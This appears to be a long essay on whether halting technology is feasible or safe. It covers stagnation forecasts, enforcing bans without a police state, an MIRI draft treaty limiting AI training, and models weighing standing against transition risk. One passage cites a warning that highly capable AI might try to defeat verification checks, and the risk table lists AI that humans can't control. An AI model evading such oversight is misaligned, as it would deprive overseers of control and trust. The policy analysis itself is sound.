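Recent evidence shows that when AI speeds up one task, the whole project can speed up by much less. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had sped up an important calculation in training the company's Gemini models by 23 per cent, but this cut total training time by only 1 per cent. The same can happen to research as a whole. If AI made half the work in a laboratory instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the laboratory would only double its speed.

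Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who use AI in their research publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. Across science as a whole, however, AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower. Productive scientists may just be quicker to adopt new tools, and most of the papers studied were written before today's AI systems existed. The study is a reason not to treat more papers as proof of more progress, but we can't infer from it how much a far more capable system would discover.

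Even limited gains from AI could prevent a standstill. In the calculation with a constant number of researchers, progress continued slowly without any help from AI. Invention would come close to stopping only if AI contributed almost nothing and the number of human researchers fell a long way.

### Forecasts of stagnation

In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the chance of stagnation this century at 35 per cent. He considered it the most likely of four broad possibilities, and gave about 30 per cent to a burst of growth faster than any before. Around the same time, five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a combined estimate of 5 per cent, with individual answers from 1 to 10 per cent.

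Much of the disagreement was about AI. MacAskill gave a third of his probability to explosive growth or an AI takeover. In the remaining cases, stagnation has about an even chance by his estimates. He has since told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he has "really changed" his view of how soon advanced AI might arrive, and that he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. That should lower his 35 per cent estimate for stagnation, unless people decide to stop AI. A successful ban on AI would make it more likely that everything else slows down without anyone choosing it.

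These forecasts are also about slower economic growth, which is much more likely than an end to invention. Growth could slow as MacAskill predicts, and someone could still develop the engineered virus that Suleyman fears.

MacAskill worried that stagnation might last a very long time. He reasoned that if it had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years, its expected length would be over a thousand years. Most of that average comes from the ten-thousand-year case, which would require every society to remain stuck, since a single society that started inventing again would be enough to end the stagnation.

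A worldwide standstill, like a ban, ends if any one society breaks it. If 20 societies each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of restarting progress, the stagnation would have only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. So it matters whether they are all stuck for the same reason. In AEI's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* (2024), the economist Lynne Kiesling distinguishes two explanations for why technology might slow down. The investor Peter Thiel blames institutions that have become too cautious, while the energy scholar Vaclav Smil thinks the great inventions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were an exception we shouldn't expect to see again.

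A country with bolder institutions could escape the slowdown if Thiel is right, and others would probably copy it. But if Smil is right, every country faces the same difficulty, and the slowdown could last much longer. A worldwide fall in population would also affect every country, although a few communities with large families might eventually reverse it. MacAskill feared that a single global culture could similarly slow every society at once by making them all cautious.

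A society can make thousands of cautious decisions about reactors, medicines and building permits without anyone deciding that technology as a whole should stop. A severe and lasting slowdown is therefore possible, though advanced AI makes it less likely, and a complete end to invention is much less likely still. Jon Askonas, a political scientist who shares Thiel's diagnosis, called his 2023 essay *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, but either outcome would result from many separate decisions rather than from a policy that anyone could pick. A government that cut research budgets to bring one about would be choosing a standstill, and its rivals would have the usual reasons to carry on.

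## Whether enforcing a ban requires a police state

Some people accept that the world could stop a technology but think it would have to become a dystopia to do so. They argue as follows:

1. A lasting ban has to stop everyone who could develop the technology.
2. Stopping everyone requires worldwide monitoring and an authority strong enough to punish anyone who disobeys.
3. An authority with those powers is the dystopia that people feared.

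If this is right, a moratorium isn't distinct from the dilemma's two outcomes, because it can last only by turning into one of them.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, famously argued for giving up dangerous technologies in a 2000 essay for Wired. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things on the scale of atoms) and robotics because their products might be able to copy themselves. He considered escaping into space and building defensive shields, but rejected both. That left relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

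Joy admitted that a ban would be hard to enforce. He thought the difficulty depended on how easily inspectors could tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case, since military work was reasonably separate from commercial work and other countries could measure the radioactivity from tests. The newer technologies would be harder to inspect because companies develop them for ordinary markets. Joy therefore expected verification "on an unprecedented scale" and strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

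Joy wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, only much larger. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union break it in secret for years. In his essay, Joy also recalls a more promising model, a plan the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and others drew up in 1946. An international agency would have taken over all dangerous nuclear work, including the production of bomb material. Inspectors wouldn't have had to judge a country's intentions, because any country that ran its own enrichment plant would already have been breaking the rules. The United Nations never adopted the version the United States proposed.

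In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) shared most of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that nobody can give up a field such as nanotechnology, because it results from many separate projects to make things smaller. He also argued that banning the whole field would push it underground, where only the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have the deadly expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In CIO's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he added that pursuing broad bans would distract people from developing defences.

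Kurzweil expected underground research to continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". Secrecy doesn't make research impossible, but it does make it slower and worse, because a secret laboratory can't advertise for staff, publish its results or openly order equipment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own factory for making the nerve agent sarin. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed at least 13 people, but it could have killed far more with purer sarin and a better way of spreading it.

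Kurzweil also accepted that the police would need computer-assisted surveillance, and pointed out that intelligence agencies were already scanning phone calls for particular words. So although he rejected a broad ban, he was still prepared to let the police monitor communications, whereas Joy wanted inspectors to monitor laboratories and companies.

### Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes one form the most intensive surveillance could take, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon. The name comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without being seen.

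"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" imagines a surveillance system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers.

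Bostrom calculates that monitoring everybody would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person a year. That is true only if world GDP per person is above $14,000. The check in the table uses rounded population and GDP figures.

| Year and measure of GDP | Population | World GDP | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market exchange rates | 7.7 billion | $88 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% |
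| 2019, adjusted for price differences | 7.7 billion | $135 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2025, market exchange rates | 8.2 billion | $117 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 1.0% |

The estimate is roughly right, and the total would be less than half of what the world spends on its armed forces. But Bostrom's $140 is an assumed future price, and it would have to cover officers as well as cameras. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people, or one for every 180 residents. At that ratio, the world would need 45 million officers. If each earned $14,000 a year, their wages alone would come to $78 per person monitored, so the system would be cheap only if AI did nearly all the monitoring.

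Bostrom thinks governments without such a system might jail people on weak evidence. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters in the world, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping the number that low would require a test that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about eight million innocent people would go to prison. The world's prisons hold about 11 million people today.

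Surveillance by national governments wouldn't be enough if some of them refused to set it up. If one person could use a pathogen to kill billions, Bostrom thinks even one refusal would be unacceptable, including from a well-run state that was protecting its citizens' privacy. Some global authority would have to compel that state to comply. But he warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone show that there was a better way to live.

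Bostrom suggests that, as safeguards, governments could build the system in advance but leave most of it switched off, or require several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it. He acknowledges that even an unused system, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", would make oppression more likely. But he also worries that waiting to build one could be fatal, since it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread within days.

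The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government but not for new dangers. He also says he has seen no data showing that individuals and small groups can do more damage over time. That is a fair objection to building the Panopticon now, but we can't learn much from a trend in past weapons about a discovery nobody has made yet.

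Bostrom's Panopticon is an alternative to stopping technology, though it is often used to illustrate what a ban would require. He argues that surveillance and global governance together would make it safe to continue developing most technologies, even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The Panopticon involves watching everybody because the aim is to catch people using a weapon they can make from ordinary materials. Enforcing a ban on developing that weapon in the first place might require watching far fewer people.

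### An indefinite pause on AI

In 2023 Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who both write about AI risk, applied the enforcement argument to an indefinite pause on AI. Belrose argued that a global government strong enough to enforce such a pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett thought sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, though he admitted he was uncertain.

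The argument that enforcing a ban requires a police state assumes that training AI will keep getting cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. If an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, that trend would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Programmers also keep finding ways to train AI with less computation. By one estimate, the amount needed for image recognition halves every nine months. Together, the two trends would cancel the increase in about two years. Eventually a small group could train a dangerous system on ordinary computers. To prevent that, governments would have to police research papers and private conversations.

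These trends might not continue under a ban, though. Chips get cheaper because companies spend heavily on improving them, and a ban could cover chip factories. Researchers would find fewer improvements to AI if investors left the field and nobody could legally test ideas on a large computer. Progress might still continue slowly, so the argument is more convincing about a ban becoming harder to enforce over time than about when it would fail.

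A police state might not last longer than ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. Any regime that wants to enforce a ban for centuries has to persuade each new generation of officials that the ban is worth keeping, and the previous generation's fear won't persuade them. A strong taboo could work better. Few biologists today want to clone a person, even though nobody monitors their homes to prevent it.

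### What makes a ban easier to enforce

The second step of the enforcement argument is too general. Enforcement is lighter when few people can develop the technology, when they need something scarce to do so, and when others can see what they are doing.

| Technology | Who can make it | Scarce inputs | What others can see | Whom inspectors watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States with large programmes | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Big plants, radioactive traces, test explosions | Nuclear sites |
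| Chemical weapons | States and a few wealthy groups | Some ingredients, though many have legal uses | Traces of chemicals, but the plants look ordinary | Chemical factories and stores |
| Ozone-depleting substances | Chemical companies | Specialized factories | Gases in the air | Manufacturers and traders |
| Synthetic DNA | Many companies, and laboratories with their own machines | Synthesizers and their supplies | Very little | Suppliers and their customers |
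| Advanced AI | A few companies, and more as costs fall | Advanced chips | Large data centres, but not small ones | Chip makers and data centres |

Nuclear material is the most favourable case for inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks it in more than 180 countries for roughly €150 million a year, several thousand times less than the Panopticon would cost. The inspectors sometimes fail. They missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

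Chemical weapons are harder to inspect for, because ordinary factories can use many of the same ingredients to make pesticides or plastics. In 2023 the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed that its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, kept some of its weapons and went on using them. The convention has removed most of the world's chemical weapons, but it can't guarantee that nobody makes more.

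The ban on ozone-depleting substances shows how detectable violations can make enforcement easier. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas once common in refrigerators and foam, had been rising for several years. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Because scientists could detect the gas in the air, nobody had to search homes or read private messages.

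DNA synthesis is a much less favourable case. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered by mail for about $100,000. Many suppliers now check their customers and compare orders with the genes of known pathogens, but not every country requires this. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone, so that nobody else needs a synthesizer. The companies could then check every order without watching the public. This would have to happen before laboratories bought too many synthesizers of their own. Screening might still miss a new pathogen designed with software, if its genes don't match those of any known pathogen.

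Advanced AI chips fall in between. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The chips are much harder to track after they leave the factory. The United States restricts their export to China, but the Center for a New American Security, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken about 140,000 there in 2024. Unlike uranium, a trained AI system is software, so anyone who obtains it can copy it.

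A ban can succeed without stopping everyone. The ozone layer can recover even if a few factories cheat, and nine countries have nuclear weapons but have not destroyed the world so far. Enforcement needs to be near-perfect when a single breach could cause a catastrophe. Mass surveillance is hardest to avoid when a technology is that dangerous and also cheap, easy to hide and made from common materials. Easy nukes have all of these features, and an engineered pathogen might come close.

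A ban on all new technology would be harder to enforce than any case in the table, because inventors in different fields don't share a scarce input. Inspectors would also have to judge whether a chemist was making a known battery or a new one. Governments could do a good deal without spying by refusing patents for new inventions and preventing shops from selling them. Companies would have little reason to invent products they couldn't sell. But a government could develop a secret weapon without patenting or selling it, and the weapon would give it a bigger advantage if everyone else had stopped developing technology.

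### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. The agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would stop companies and governments from training more capable systems, but people could keep using existing AI and factories could keep making chips.

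The draft would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the upper limit. So a person with a few chips in a garage could be left alone, at least for now.

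Inspectors would have to monitor the registered groups continuously on site, or owners would have to switch the chips off until better ways to check were ready. Less invasive checks at sensitive sites might make the agreement more acceptable, although other members might think it unfair to have different rules. The draft also discusses "breakout time", the time between someone starting to build superintelligence and succeeding. Destroying chips would lengthen it, because anyone breaking the agreement would first have to replace them, but everyone would lose the benefits of those chips.

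The main criticism of plans like this, which follows from Barnett's argument, is that tracking chips works only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of them. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every nine months, then after three years 16 chips could do in less than four months what once took them five years. To prevent this, the draft treaty would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. Enforcing that ban comes closest to the feared dystopia. Inspectors can count chips, but to check on research they would have to know what scientists are working on, and scientists can share a good idea in an email.

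*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, since looking for secret data centres might not work. It also warns that checks may be very hard to protect against highly capable AI that tries to defeat them. Delay would make verification harder. The draft treaty's position in August 2025 was that existing AI couldn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new systems. AI systems have become much more useful to researchers since then, so inspectors would already have to pay more attention to what existing systems are doing.

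Governments enforcing a ban would also have to deal with countries that refused to join. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. Such a threat could start a war, which is a serious drawback of the proposal, but it wouldn't require anybody to watch ordinary citizens, as a police state does.

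MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (P. Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes "authoritarian lock-in" among the main risks of continuing to develop AI. A government that controlled very powerful AI might never lose power, so leaving AI unrestricted could also end in dystopia.

Governments currently lack the will to sign anything so strict. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about restraint within countries than between them, but says that governments' willingness could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. But if governments wait until dangerous AI is cheap, they will need far more intrusive checks than they would today.

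### Watching a few developers or everybody else

If a technology would let anybody cause a catastrophe, people won't keep their current freedom once it exists. Suleyman expects governments to respond to such a technology with mass surveillance. Critics often compare a ban with the freedom people have now, but it is fairer to compare watching those who might develop the technology with later watching everyone who might use it.

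Even if inspectors watched every full-time researcher as closely as the Panopticon would watch everyone, they would be watching only about one in 900 of the world's people. For one line of research, the number could be a few hundred people. Bostrom notes that some dangerous technologies may at first require special equipment and expertise. While they do, closer checks on people applying to work in certain laboratories could reduce the risk. Once the technologies become easy to use, the same checks would achieve very little.

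After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, for example, laboratories destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them away. Since 1984 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially kept any. Guarding two laboratories is much less intrusive than searching every freezer in the world. In 2014, however, workers in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus in a government storage room. The horsepox experiment also suggests that a skilled team might be able to build smallpox without a sample.

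Acting early works only if people know what to look for, and before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, nobody did. It also helps less if many laboratories are a step or two away from the dangerous discovery. Even so, when people can foresee a danger, a ban may protect them from a police state, because governments might respond to a first attack with measures more repressive than the ban.

### A world government that stops inventing

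According to the enforcement argument, a standstill would require tyranny, but a tyranny might also cause a standstill that nobody had sought. The economist Bryan Caplan gives some reason to expect this in an essay on totalitarianism for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

In extracts he published on Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the worst totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and asks whether they had to be. He thinks their weak point is succession. The founders believe in the system, but their successors may not, especially if they have seen how people live elsewhere. A regime could keep future leaders away from foreign influence, but then it would risk falling dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could close itself off completely and might last much longer.

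Caplan's argument about how long such a government would last also has a consequence for technology. If rivals force a dictatorship to keep up, a dictatorship without rivals can safely stop inventing. It would also have a motive, since new ways of communicating or making weapons might help its opponents. In 1948 the Soviet government effectively banned genetics, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had convinced Stalin that it was false and politically suspect. Soviet biologists fell far behind, and the field recovered only in the 1960s. Progress abroad made the mistake hard to ignore, but there would have been none if the Soviet Union had ruled the whole world.

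A standstill enforced by a police state wouldn't be a third option, because the world would already be in the dystopia. The standstill might also be incomplete. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, science has almost disappeared except where it helps the rulers wage war or control people. A real dictatorship might similarly ban most inventions but keep improving its surveillance cameras.

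Caplan guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about half a per cent per century. He also argues in Econlib (2008) that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring about this greater one.

That warning applies to some bans much more than others. A treaty that sends inspectors to chip factories leaves its members independent, and countries such as the United States and China would still be rivals in most things. Their citizens could still compare countries, and a repressive government would still have to worry about falling behind. A single world authority with its own police and army would remove these checks on repression. A ban on all technology might well need such an authority, because so many people in so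 many industries could break it, but a ban on one technology with a few visible suppliers probably would not.

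## Whether stopping lowers the total risk over time

Suppose governments could enforce a halt to new technology without creating a police state. People would be safe from future inventions, but they would still live with nuclear missiles, DNA synthesizers and volcanoes for as long as the halt lasted. Whether they would be safer overall depends on how much risk from these remaining dangers accumulates over that time.

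In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, so two decades with large nuclear arsenals are roughly twice as dangerous as one. A step risk arises once, during the transition from one level of technology to another. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. State risks are a reason to move quickly if there is a safer condition to reach, while step risks are a reason to stop and look for the dangers first.

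A permanent standstill avoids every future transition risk but keeps today's standing risks.

### The risks that would remain

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is r and never changes, the chance of getting through t years without one is:

survival = e^(−rt)

At 0.1 per cent a year, that chance is 90 per cent over a century and 37 per cent over a thousand years.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this reasoning in 2019 to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, its chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. The genus *Homo* is about ten times as old, and its survival suggests that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. At that rate, a world that had stopped technology would face about a 0.1 per cent risk of natural extinction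 over a thousand years.

Nuclear weapons have no such record. Even if the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding it for the past eighty years. For dangers like this we have to rely on people's judgement. The table gives the main estimates behind Ord's overall figure of one in six. He offers them as rough orders of magnitude.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years | Would it remain after a standstill? |
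|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Partly |
| AI that humans can't control | 1 in 10 | Mostly not |
| Unforeseen dangers from technology | 1 in 30 | Mostly not |

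The first five add up to about 0.3 per cent a century, or 0.003 per cent a year. If the whole risk from engineered pandemics also remained, the total would be nearly 0.04 per cent a year. On Ord's figures, a standstill would avoid most of the danger, because most of it comes from technology that people have yet to develop.

But the dilemma also includes catastrophes that humanity would survive, and these are more likely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median answer was 8 per cent among the experts and 4 per cent among the superforecasters, or about 0.1 and 0.05 per cent a year.

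### Three illustrative cases

Suppose first that a frozen world faces a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year. If development continues, the world goes through a transition with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, after which the risk is 0.001 per cent a year.

In the second case, the frozen world is already as safe as the world after the transition, with a risk of 0.001 per cent a year.

| Years from now | Survival if frozen at 0.1% a year | Survival if frozen at 0.001% a year | Survival after a 20% transition, then 0.001% a year |
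|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% | 80% |
| 225 | 80% | 99.8% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% | 72% |

Freezing at 0.1 per cent is safer for about 225 years, and then development is safer. Freezing at 0.001 per cent stays safer however long we wait, because people would take the 20 per cent risk and gain no safety from it. In general, development catches up after this many years:

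break-even time = −ln(1 − p) / (yearly risk if frozen − yearly risk afterwards)

Here p is the transition risk. If we use Ord's estimate of 0.003 per cent for the risk in the frozen world, the break-even time is roughly 10,000 years. If we include all the risk he estimates from engineered pandemics, it falls to about 600 years.

The third case is a temporary halt. The world pauses for 20 years at a standing risk of 0.1 per cent a year and uses the time to cut the transition risk from 20 to 15 per cent. It has a 98 per cent chance of getting through the pause and then an 85 per cent chance of getting through the transition, which gives 83 per cent overall, compared with 80 per cent without the pause. The pause would be worthwhile even if the same improvement took 60 years. But if 20 years of work left the transition risk above 18.4 per cent, the pause would increase the total risk.

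The first case makes development look better than it may be, because it includes only one transition. Suppose people who keep inventing face a 20 per cent transition risk every 200 years. After five transitions, their chance of survival is about 32 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the frozen world. They would have done better to stop after the first transition, if they could tell which invention had made them safe.

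It also treats the frozen world's risk as known. Uncertainty about that risk changes the result, as uncertainty about the length of a ban did. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.199 per cent a year, rather than known to be 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving a thousand years rises from 37 to 56 per cent.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

In the first case, the world becomes a hundred times safer after the transition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason to expect technology to have a similar effect in the long run.

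Their first model leaves policy out. The yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and the world passes through each level of technology once. Faster development means less time at each level, so it can lower the total risk even if the next few levels are more dangerous than this one. If development stops, the world stays at one level forever. If the yearly risk at that level is above zero and never changes, catastrophe is certain in the end.

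This doesn't explain why later levels should be safer. In their second model, a society can give up some consumption to reduce risk, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The yearly risk is:

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

As before, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so new technology is dangerous if people do nothing about it, and that β is larger than both α and 1. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles what people could consume and they consume the same amount as before, x halves. With these values, the risk becomes 2 × ¼, or half what it was.

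A rich society has more reason to make this sacrifice, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty, while staying alive matters at least as much. In the model, a number called γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, a society that becomes ten times richer loses only a tenth as much well-being from giving up 1 per cent of its consumption. So the yearly risk may rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The world has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence supports a value that high.

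They set today's risk at 0.1 per cent a year, taken from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. In their simulation, the yearly risk peaks in about 25 years and the long-run chance of survival is 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause would lower it by about 0.6 points, so even a small cut in some separate transition risk would outweigh that loss. A permanent standstill would reduce the long-run chance of survival to zero.

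Very slow progress would also end in catastrophe eventually. With the simulation's numbers, the world has any chance of lasting indefinitely only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. In the earlier calculation, where the number of researchers is constant, technology grows only as about the cube root of time.

The model requires a rich society to make large sacrifices for safety, though. A century after people in the simulation start paying for safety, they are giving up at least 70 per cent of what they could consume. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, about a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is far too low, partly because it leaves out the consumption that people give up through regulation. Low spending today doesn't contradict the simulation, in which people don't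 start paying for another 25 years, but nobody has yet seen a society make a sacrifice on that scale.

The model also has a single planner making the choices, whereas real governments have rivals. In an online discussion of the paper's first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive governments to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. This objection is strong, because the United States built thousands of nuclear warheads even though it was rich enough to afford safety.

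Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. The world may survive if technology advances slowly enough for the measures to keep ahead of it, but catastrophe becomes certain if technology speeds up too much. They also say that their argument doesn't count against regulating risky technologies, since severe regulation is what keeps the rich society in their model safe.

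### If the danger comes from inventing

The case for development is weaker if the risk comes from inventing technologies rather than from living with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that complete stagnation would then be the safest path.

Charles Jones makes this assumption in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where he asks when people should stop using AI. In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. They can switch it off at any time, keep what they have gained and face no further danger.

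When people should stop AI depends on how much they value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent at a 1 per cent risk of death, so people should continue until they value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts with a ratio of six. If γ is 1, the ratio takes 40 years to reach ten. By then people are 55 times richer, but their chance of surviving that long was only 67 per cent. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 96 per cent chance of survival. If AI also reduced deaths from disease, Jones finds that people should accept a much larger risk, because they would be weighing it against lives saved as well as extra consumption.

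Jones's planner accepts some risk of extinction for the sake of wealth. Someone who cared only about survival would never turn the AI on, because in this model the world without it is perfectly safe. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize a growing body of research for assuming this. They argue that once any risky technology exists, the rate of development that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

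It could still be much slower than today's. Suppose the world takes T years to reach a safer level of technology and faces a standing risk of 0.1 per cent a year on the way. Suppose also that haste is dangerous, so the transition adds a risk of 2/T. The total is roughly:

total risk = 0.001 × T + 2/T

The total risk is 0.21 whether the journey takes 10 years or 200. The safest journey takes about 45 years and has a total risk of 0.09. With these invented numbers, both stopping and rushing would be mistakes.

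The paper shows that a permanent halt is unsafe if there is any standing risk, but whether slowing down would help depends on how dangerous haste is and how fast technology is already advancing. The business newsletter 2PM misses this distinction in *Strategy* (2026) when it concludes from the newer version of the paper that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking".

### How long to wait

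A pause is worth continuing for as long as it improves the chance of a safe transition faster than the standing risk accumulates. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, works this out for superintelligent AI. If safety research cuts the transition risk by a fraction s each year and the standing risk is r, people should go ahead when the transition risk has fallen to:

acceptable transition risk = r / (r + s)

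In Binder's example, s is 10 per cent and r is 0.1 per cent, so the acceptable risk is about 1 per cent. If the transition risk starts at 20 per cent, it takes about 30 years to fall to that level, and the overall chance of survival is 96 per cent. Progress in the third case above was much slower, at about 1.4 per cent a year. If it continued at that rate, the best pause would last about 78 years and give an 86 per cent chance of survival.

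Binder's model assumes that a successful transition ends the danger. If there is any constant risk of extinction until then, the model implies that people should eventually deploy the AI, however dangerous it is, because waiting forever makes extinction certain. This conclusion doesn't hold if the AI would leave the world no safer than before, as in the second case.

The acceptable risk also depends on whose survival counts. A government that believes it has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year would deploy its AI once the transition risk fell to about 9 per cent, long before doing so made sense for humanity. Binder points out that sharing a safety technique could therefore make the world less safe. If the technique cut the transition risk from 12 to 8 per cent, that government would deploy immediately instead of waiting.

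Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) recommends much shorter pauses for a similar reason. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, in this case ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day. He assumes that people alive now have an average of 40 years left, and that successful AI would raise this to 1,400. Going ahead then increases their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

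Bostrom considers the risk to each living person, who has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. That is 25 times the standing risk to humanity in Binder's example. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year in both, it is best to go ahead once the transition risk falls to about 19 per cent in Bostrom's simple model, compared with 1 per cent in Binder's example. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best pause lasts a few months in Bostrom's model and 30 years in Binder's example. Most of the difference comes from counting deaths from old age, which don't threaten humanity's survival.

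When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for discussion, he said he had set aside the question of which timing would minimize existential risk, and might never return to it. The short pauses in his paper are therefore not evidence that a long pause would increase the total risk to humanity.

A higher average number of remaining years isn't necessarily better for people alive today. If a treatment killed 96 people in every 100 and gave the other four 1,400 more years each, the average would be 56 years, compared with 40 without it. Few people would call that an improvement. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

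In Bostrom's more detailed models, a pause can be worthwhile once a system is ready but before it is fully used. He expects safety to improve fastest in the weeks and months after the system is ready, because researchers can learn much more about a dangerous system once they have it to test. He recommends developing it quickly and then waiting before using it fully, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This works only if the builders can contain the system while they test it and are willing to wait with rivals close behind.

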